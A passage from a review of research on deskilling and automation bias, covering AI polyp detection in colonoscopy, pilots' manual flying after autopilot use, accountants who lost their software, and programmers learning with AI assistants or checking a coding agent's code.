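The fall was also uneven. Among the five female endoscopists, the detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. Rates also fell most at the centres that started highest. The researchers suggest that this may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period, partly due to luck, tends to be followed by a more ordinary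 one. This can explain why some groups fell more than others, but not why the overall average fell. Because the result depends so much on five people, it is a weak basis for predicting how other endoscopists will respond.

Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist interviewed by GI & Hepatology News, said his detection rate might vary by eight points or more by chance over so few procedures. That is a good reason to ignore the results of individual endoscopists, who averaged about 76 unaided colonoscopies each across both periods, but it matters less for the combined figures.

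Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues answer that the short window is an advantage, because experienced endoscopists would not otherwise change much in that time. Both points are reasonable. The short span makes a lasting loss of ability unlikely, and it also makes slow drift an unlikely cause of the fall. It does not rule out seasonal differences, which Sánchez mentions, since the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter.

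Budzyń and Romańczyk initially told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They and their co-author Yuichi Mori were later more cautious, calling the study hypothesis-generating and saying that trials must now establish whether the effect is real. They were replying to critics including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter is also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

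### Lost ability, less effort or a changed gaze

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular users of AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A clinic might correct these changes in effort with a reminder, whereas a lost ability would need retraining.

Van de Sande and colleagues offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably detects polyps, endoscopists may focus less on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining, including the folds where polyps hide. This could be sensible while the AI is on, but it becomes dangerous when the AI is off or misses a polyp, unless the hospital has made sure that staff can still find polyps without it.

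Each explanation predicts something different on days without AI.

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Lost ability | Endoscopists miss polyps they look straight at, even when asked to search as carefully as they can |
| Less effort | Inspections are shorter or more careless, and detection recovers quickly when endoscopists try harder |
| Changed gaze | Inspections last as long as before, but the endoscopists' eyes cover less of the screen |

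The Polish study cannot distinguish between them. It did not record withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, or track eye movements. Researchers could also run the AI afterwards on recordings of unaided colonoscopies to see whether a missed polyp had appeared on the screen or the endoscopist had never brought it into view. To test ability directly, they could show endoscopists the same videos before and after months of using AI.

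Eye-tracking offers some evidence that AI changes how people look at colonoscopy video. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, had 21 people watch 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, once with the AI's boxes and once without, three weeks apart. The median distance their eyes travelled was 233 centimetres with the boxes and 249 without. In videos without polyps, where viewers had to keep searching, it was 330 with the boxes and 369 without. The researchers suspect that viewers were waiting for a box to appear.

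The boxes did not help these viewers find polyps. With or without them, the viewers found a median of 16 out of 17 and took about 2.9 seconds to react to each, although the AI typically marked a polyp after 1.2 seconds. They also mistook healthy tissue for a polyp more often with the boxes (a median of six times, compared with four). The experiment shows complacency while the AI is on, but not that the narrower gaze persists once the AI is off, as it would have to in order to explain the Polish result.

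Endoscopists' gaze may be easy to retrain. GastroAGI's *EYE-SIGHT Trial* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which live feedback encouraged endoscopists to look towards the edges of the screen, and these endoscopists found more adenomas without spending longer on the inspection. If AI narrows endoscopists' gaze, similar feedback might widen it again, though the trial did not test this.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

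Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
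|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the AI, but there was no clear sign that the gain lasted. After the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists, though not between patients, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in the first and last phases.

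The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it conflicts with the Polish one less than it may seem. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than five millimetres, so it would not have detected the same problem if the Polish endoscopists mainly missed tiny adenomas.

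The endoscopists in Poland were also still alternating between days with and without AI, while those in Norway had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the endoscopists had probably picked up a habit more than lost an ability. A study could test whether deskilling fades by plotting detection week by week after the AI is removed, since an average over a whole phase would hide a short dip.

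Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegians relied on the AI very little. They had to turn it on themselves, and it did not improve their results. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* and found that the early-career ones often responded to every alert, while most of the late-career ones had stopped using the AI because its false alarms distracted them. Endoscopists who ignore the AI should lose little skill from having it. In Poland, by contrast, the equipment turned the AI on automatically.

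A larger study provides stronger evidence against deskilling. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, observed a Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, matched so that the two groups had similar patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was installed improved at unaided colonoscopy, while the others showed no significant change.

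An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), suggests that skilled endoscopists may learn from the AI. But every endoscopist in the comparison worked at a hospital with AI, so they might have improved through three years of practice without it. The editorial also notes that the study covered only one hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that endoscopists found more adenomas overall with AI, but significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers without it. The letter suggests that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial polyps at the expense of dangerous ones. However, an earlier conference abstract on the study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma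 Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant difference in advanced adenomas, with detection rates of 4.1% with AI and 4.7% without. The patients examined without AI may also have had more cancers, despite the matching. If the letter is right, a stable or rising adenoma detection rate would be poor evidence that endoscopists had kept their skill at finding dangerous lesions.

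There is weak evidence that AI can help trainees learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained without it. The study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. The results show no sign of the failure to learn that researchers have looked for among novice programmers.

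The later studies make a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, at least over a few years of part-time AI use, but they do not rule out a temporary drop on days when the AI is off. Mori worked on the studies in all three countries, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the conflicting results.

### Practising without AI

Several groups recommend regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose switching it off for scheduled periods of routine work or simulation, and recording performance with and without it separately. In a letter printed beside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees, as well as structured tests and teaching on flat polyps. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy says endoscopists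 should be competent in standard procedures and clinics should monitor performance continuously.

None of these studies tested whether scheduled practice preserves skill, but the Polish centres provide some discouraging evidence. After AI was introduced, endoscopists there still did 648 of 1,382 procedures (47%) without it, far more than most proposals would require. If the fall in detection was deskilling, that much practice did not prevent it. The Japanese hospital also did about half of its colonoscopies without AI and saw no decline, but it had no comparison group that always used AI, so it is unclear whether practice was the reason.

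Practice without AI may help only if endoscopists get feedback. An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp usually finishes the procedure without knowing it, so unaided sessions could just as easily reinforce careless searching. A clinic could run the AI on a recording after each unaided session and show the endoscopist what it marked. The endoscopist would still search without help but would learn about some missed polyps, though not those that the AI also misses or that never appeared on the screen.

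Switching off the AI may also lead endoscopists to miss adenomas they would otherwise have found. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. At that rate, if the AI were turned off for one patient in ten, endoscopists would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. The difference may be smaller in everyday practice. When Zhou's hospital tried an AI for three months, the detection rate was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, and the hospital stopped using it. Simulated sessions without AI would avoid this risk to patients, but endoscopists may search differently when there is no patient.

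Without planned sessions without AI, many endoscopists will get little unaided practice. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 124 endoscopists at US veterans' hospitals. About three-quarters used AI in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

Budzyń and Romańczyk advise endoscopists to track their own detection rates with and without AI. This would reveal a large drop but probably not a moderate one. Over 100 unaided colonoscopies, an endoscopist whose true rate is 28% could easily record a rate from 19% to 37% by chance, so clinics would have to combine results from many endoscopists or many months to detect a moderate drop.

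To test the remedy properly, researchers would randomly assign endoscopists to use AI always, use it with scheduled breaks, or not use it, and then measure everyone's performance without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, they would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group. They would need more to account for differences between endoscopists, and more still to find out whether a smaller loss remained.

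## Pilots and accountants after years of automation

The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell after they had used AI for only a few months. Many airline pilots have worked with automation for most of their careers, and some accountants have left part of their work to software for years. Both cases give evidence about what happens to a skill when a machine does the work for a long time, although the machines involved are not AI in the modern sense. Autopilots and accounting programs follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, so they behave more predictably than a language model.

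An airliner's automation both advises and acts. The flight director advises by showing which way to steer, while the pilot moves the controls. The autopilot moves the controls itself, and an automatic throttle sets the engine power. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and signals the autopilot when to turn.

### The loss of Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at night and at high altitude.

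The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA concluded that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, destabilised the aircraft with inappropriate control inputs, and did not respond to the stall warning. It also found that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

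*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) lists the crash among accidents that exposed poor manual flying due to a lack of recent practice and training. But the BEA's finding about high-altitude training suggests that the pilots had never learned the skills, rather than lost them.

Researchers cannot measure deskilling from a single accident. Nobody had tested these pilots in the same emergency earlier, and nobody knows whether a crew with more manual practice would have coped with the surprise and the confusing warnings. Investigators also concentrate on flights that end badly. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the crash does not show how often pilots fail. To find that out, researchers have to test many pilots on the same failure, which they can do in a simulator.

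### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 volunteer pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. In a simulator, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with different parts of the automation switched off. The copilot worked with the researchers and did routine tasks on request, but did not point out mistakes.

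The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes when flying without the autopilot or flight director, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all of these aids off, so the skill seems to last without much practice.

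Pilots sometimes made more errors with partial automation than with none. After abandoning a landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but 2 of 32 when they controlled everything themselves. They made similar speed errors during the arrival, and the researchers suspected that pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves without the autopilot.

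Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to find their way using radio beacons and paper charts instead of the computer and its moving map.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune in the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
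| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 |

Nearly all of the 16 pilots could still operate the old equipment. Their mistakes came from not checking the chart, not working out where they were and not planning the next step. Four pilots read aloud the chart's instruction to descend and then did not descend. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after disabling the system that normally announces such faults. In the fault most like that of flight 447, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false readings until the control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half of the pilots got at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half got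 four to 13.

When only the pilot's own altimeter was faulty, five of the 16 pilots did not look at the correct one on the other side of the cockpit, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

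About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the autopilot flew, 12% when they flew by hand following the flight director's recommendations, and 7% when they flew without either system.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that whether pilots keep their navigation skills may depend on how closely they follow what the computer does. The evidence for this is weak, because with only 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and less able navigators may also have been less attentive from the start.

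Casner and colleagues inferred a decline because all 16 pilots remembered thorough training in radio navigation. They had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers or compared them with pilots who had never used a flight management computer. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer makes the inference more plausible. They trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly.

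### Recent practice and precise flying

Airline pilots usually fly take-offs and landings by hand and leave most of the rest to the autopilot, so a long-haul pilot can log thousands of hours with very little manual flying. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) studied the effect of practice by comparing long-haul pilots with short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often. An airline picked 126 of its pilots at random, 69 from its short-haul Airbus A320s and 57 from its long-haul A340s. Each flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind, without autopilot or flight director. *Stirring the Pot* later analysed the same flights in more detail. The averages below combine its figures for captains and first officers.

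| | Short-haul pilots | Long-haul pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight hours | about 6,800 | about 11,200 |
| Landings flown in the previous 30 days | 16 | 3 |
| Deviation from the ideal path, 1,000 to 270 feet above ground | 0.15 dots | 0.29 dots |

The instrument marks an aircraft's distance from the ideal path in dots, and the licensing limit is one dot. The long-haul pilots had much more experience than the short-haul pilots but strayed about twice as far. *Flying the Needles* found that recent practice predicted precision better than total flight hours or years since flight school.

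Age is an unlikely explanation, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers. The type of aircraft is harder to rule out. The A340 is several times heavier than the A320 and approaches the runway faster, and no pilot flew both. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues do not assume they are equally easy to fly by hand. Comparing pilots of the same aircraft who had made different numbers of recent landings would remove this problem.

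Effort may also explain some of the difference. Long-haul pilots were more likely to hold a steady path slightly to one side of the ideal line than to keep correcting it. Haslbeck and colleagues suggest that pilots with little practice may do this to save mental effort, because flying by hand is harder for them.

These results conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they seem to, because Casner counted only large errors, such as a needle moving all the way to the end of its scale, while Haslbeck measured fractions of a dot. A pilot can become less precise and still fly safely. However, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 7 of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the one-dot limit at some point, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers, although the captains had over four times as many flight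 hours.

### What regulators ask of airlines

*Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recommends that airlines allow and encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, at times for a whole departure or arrival, and with different combinations of the automation switched off. It recommends that the captain decide when conditions are suitable. It also advises airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

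US airlines must have their pilots practise recovering from a stall, hand-flying departures and arrivals, and flying without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA also recommends testing them on unexpected emergencies, because pilots know the standard exercises well enough to pass them without much underlying skill.

European advice is similar. In a 2013 bulletin, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reminded airlines that manual flying is important in simulator training and, when appropriate, on ordinary flights. The 2025 revision, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, is not mandatory either.

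Airlines follow this advice unevenly. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Some respondents said many airlines discourage or forbid manual practice on ordinary flights. Others said that pilots avoid it because software records every flight and flags deviations, and that the least experienced pilots practise least. The survey is small, and airlines that worry about manual flying may have been more willing to answer.

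The simulator studies give only indirect support for the policy. Pilots with more recent landings flew more precisely, which suggests that practice helps, but neither Haslbeck nor Casner randomly assigned some pilots to extra practice, as a firm test would require. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and how well their 16 pilots controlled the aircraft, although few had practised without the flight director.

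Practice also has to match the skill that is fading. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the flight director along a route stored in the computer practices manual control but does little navigating. Casner and colleagues recommend separate practice in navigation and in diagnosing faults, which pilots might do on ordinary computers. They also suggest training pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but doubt, as Bainbridge did, that people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

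### Accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines an IT service firm whose managers withdrew the software that handled its fixed assets. Fixed assets are things a company owns and uses for years, such as buildings and computers.

Accounting for fixed assets takes many small calculations. Suppose a firm buys a server for €10,000 and expects to use it for five years. It records a cost of €2,000 each year. If it sells the server after three years for €3,000, the server is still worth €4,000 on the books, so the firm must record a loss of €1,000. Someone has to apply the right rules to every item, do the calculations and report the totals. When software does this, an accountant may only have to enter what the firm has bought and sold.

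The software had seemed to work well. After it was withdrawn, the accountants struggled with work that it had done for them, which disrupted their daily routines and the firm's processes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the loss of skill latent because it was already present while the software was running but had no visible effect.

The group developed this explanation in Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. According to Aalto University, where some of the researchers work, the accounting firm in this paper discovered only after removing its system that employees could no longer perform core tasks. The paper argues that growing reliance on automation makes both workers and their managers complacent, which weakens three habits:

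- Workers stop following what the software is doing and why.
- They stop keeping up their own ability to do the task.
- They stop judging whether the results make sense.

An accountant who recalculates a few entries every month gets some practice, which normally slows the loss of skill, and also finds out when the calculation has become difficult. Without such checks, neither workers nor managers may notice the decline. Deskilling can also lead to automation bias and further loss of skill, because someone who can no longer do a calculation has little choice but to trust the software. If the software spreads the cost of a server over ten years instead of five, that person is unlikely to object.

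Pilots can also misjudge their own skill. In Gillen (2010), *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They had rated their own ability highly, but their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Airlines may not know how well their pilots fly by hand either. In the survey that Halldale reports, 30% of respondents admitted limited knowledge of this.

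The accounting case is weaker evidence of how much skill people lose than the simulator studies are. Withdrawing software disrupts an office even if nobody has forgotten anything, because staff need new spreadsheets and routines. Some employees may also have joined after the software arrived and never learned the task. But the case shows people failing at their own everyday work after their employer removed a system they relied on, which a simulator cannot show.

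### How fast skills fade and whether they return

| Skill | Evidence of decline | Evidence on speed | Evidence of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling an aircraft by hand | Less precise, but mostly adequate | Lasted well over four months without flying | None in these studies |
| Navigating, planning and diagnosing faults | Frequent and sometimes serious errors | Clear decline after four months without flying | None in these studies |
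| Operating the cockpit automation | Trouble finding information and choosing modes | Present in pilots away for 6 to 24 months | Recall improved during one simulated flight |
| Accounting for fixed assets | Staff struggled with tasks the software had done | Unknown | The firm and its staff found ways to cope |

The evidence on operating cockpit automation comes from *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA. Twenty-four pilots flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were still flying regularly, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months, and eight for 12 to 24 months. Those who had been away remembered the principles of flight, the standard stages of a trip and the terrain around Phoenix. They had more trouble remembering where to find information in the flight management computer and how its modes interact. When air traffic control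 asked them to change their climb, they took five to eight seconds longer to act.

These pilots had stopped flying altogether, so the study measures forgetting during an absence, not the effect of automation on pilots who keep working. Time away was also not the only cause of errors. Half of the 24 pilots programmed a holding pattern incorrectly, and those who were still flying made this mistake about as often as the others. Some pilots may never have known the procedure well.

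Eleven of the absent pilots returned about five months later. Some who had earlier accepted a request to climb faster now refused it because they did not want to do the arithmetic. Of the five who accepted, three miscalculated the rate of climb they needed.

Recovery can start quickly. Pilots who had struggled to prepare the cockpit in Phoenix remembered more as the flight went on, without any retraining. Some of what they had apparently lost was still in memory, and a familiar setting was enough to bring it back. This does not show that they regained their full speed or accuracy. One pilot who had been away for more than a year admitted having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

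It is less clear how much skill the accountants recovered. Staff can produce the reports again by building a spreadsheet or asking a colleague who remembers the rules, without being able to do the calculations themselves. A manager who looked only at the reports would not notice this lack of skill, just as before the software was withdrawn.

A slow return of skill matters more when the person needs the skill soon. The crew of flight 447 had less than five minutes to regain control of the plane. An accountant can usually look up a rule before the books close, and a pilot who has been away can retrain before carrying passengers.

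## Programmers who learn with AI assistants and check AI agents' code

Pilots learned to fly by hand before automation took over most of the flying, but many programmers now have an AI assistant write code in a language or library they haven't yet learned to use. They also hand whole tasks to AI agents and check the finished work. One experiment from 2026 measured how much software engineers learned when an assistant helped them with something new, and another from the same year measured how often people caught mistakes in an agent's code.

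### Learning a new library with an assistant

The experiment on learning comes from the AI company Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers two small tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code for the programming language Python. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. All the engineers had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio.

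The researchers randomly assigned 26 engineers to work with an AI assistant and 26 to work without one. Both groups had instructions and could search the web. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered questions in a chat window. It had access to the engineer's code and could write a complete solution on request, but the engineer decided what to use, so it was an advisory system. Everyone had up to 35 minutes. The researchers told the engineers that a quiz would follow but asked them to work as fast as they could. Neither group could use AI in the quiz.

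| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Errors met while coding (median) | 1 | 3 |

The quiz averages come from Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the 67% may be slightly too high. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 100, but chance could easily explain the two-minute difference in speed.

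The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked engineers to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think engineers without AI learned to debug by running into more errors and resolving them alone. This fits Bainbridge's view that people come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Engineers were randomly assigned to the groups, but the researchers had not planned to break the scores down by type of question, so the debugging result is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

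The trial measured failure to learn rather than deskilling, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. It lasted only about an hour. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these do not establish a durable loss of skill.

### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members into six patterns.

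| How engineers used the assistant | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
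| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 engineers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 33%. The researchers randomised only whether engineers had the assistant, and the engineers chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable, and might have scored well anyway. So although the top group's average is close to the average without AI, it doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who use it to understand their work. The group without AI also included less curious engineers, so comparing all of it with only the better half of the AI group biases the result in the assistant's favour.

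*Epistemic Transfer* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that compared different kinds of AI help in high-school mathematics. Unrestricted AI improved students' performance during practice but lowered their later unaided performance. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided that harm. This makes it more plausible that how engineers used the assistant affected what they learned.

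Slowing people down may not help by itself, since engineers who typed out the assistant's code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

### Conflicting results on learning

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar gap among 55 computer science students, who completed three introductory tasks with either ChatGPT or a web search. The ChatGPT group's code scored 89%, against 69% for the web search group. But the ChatGPT group correctly answered only 41% of questions about the tasks straight afterwards, against 53% for the web search group, and 39% two days later, against 52%. Both groups forgot little over those two days, so the gap arose while they were working or soon after. Some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which are harder to remember if ChatGPT wrote them.

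In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who sees an "odd disconnect between performance and learning". He says people perform well by borrowing skills from the AI without developing those skills themselves.

Studies of programming courses are less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 students. When the exam barred AI, students who had studied with it scored an average of 0.06 standard deviations lower than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher. That average gap is far smaller than the one in the Anthropic trial, where the AI group scored 0.74 standard deviations lower. When students could use AI in the exam, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. However, results varied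 widely between the ten studies, and only four were randomised experiments.

*It's Complicated* (2026) describes an earlier trial with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. An AI code generator improved their work during practice but made no significant difference to how well they did without it, either immediately or a week later.

An experiment outside programming found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI worked with it, for instance by asking it to explain concepts, while 9% mainly had it do the work for them. The gains faded for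 that 9%, but here too the students had chosen how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the result.

The learners' goals may explain part of the conflict. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to how well they did. Anthropic's engineers received a flat fee and were told to hurry. Students on a course also have weeks to learn and an exam to prepare for. None of these studies varied the incentive while keeping the task the same, so this is a guess. If it is right, AI may do the most harm to learning in ordinary jobs, where employers mainly want the work finished.

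### Checking an agent's finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check code they did not write. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent acted rather than recommended: it changed the file directly, without the approval prompts that many products use. Participants could then read or edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. Their code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

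Each participant met three conditions twice, in an order that varied between participants:

- **Correct code:** the agent's code met every requirement and passed the checks.
- **Hidden defect:** the code broke a requirement but still passed the checks.
- **Visible failure:** the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Participants who had fixed the defect were barely more confident, so asking programmers how sure they are would reveal little about whether their code works.

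Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference does not prove that longer checking finds more defects.

The study had no group that wrote the code unaided. People make and overlook mistakes in their own code too, so automation bias cannot account for all 43 failures. The result also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In one task, the code had to combine overlapping classes in the same room, but it wrongly combined back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. One participant in 12 fixed this defect, while nine in 12 fixed the one in a task involving refunds.

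### Where the checking broke down

The refund task shows that a successful check depends on which case is tested. The code had to add up each customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. If a customer paid €50 and then got €50 back, the total should be zero, but the faulty code would give €50. Testing that case exposes the mistake. Rerunning the supplied example might not, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled cancelled charges correctly.

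Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got on each of the 71 tasks.

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
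| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested anything specific to the task, though many of them were still active. Some asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for, so the agent had to work out where it might have gone wrong. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a record of their activity would have made their oversight look much better than it was.

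Most of the Berlin students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened the readings that contradicted it. Only five of the failures here involved a programmer who had already seen contradicting evidence. Programmers often have to create that evidence themselves, which requires some idea of what could be wrong.

Participants did better with practice and feedback. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them how well their first three solutions had done. They were about as likely to do extra checks in both halves, but in the second they more often recognised what the results meant. The improvement might not carry over to ordinary work, since one participant began to check more thoroughly after concluding that the questions might contain a trap.

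### After a visible failure

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between.

The first figure comes from only 12 people and the second from only six. Chance would produce such a difference about one time in 20, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for differences in task difficulty.

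Fading caution alone doesn't easily explain the drop to 9%. Participants fixed about 39% of hidden defects that came before a visible failure, so if a failure raised their vigilance and the effect then faded, detection should have returned to about that level. Perhaps one correct result after a failure makes people especially trusting, but with six people, chance is at least as likely an explanation. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of hidden defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one.

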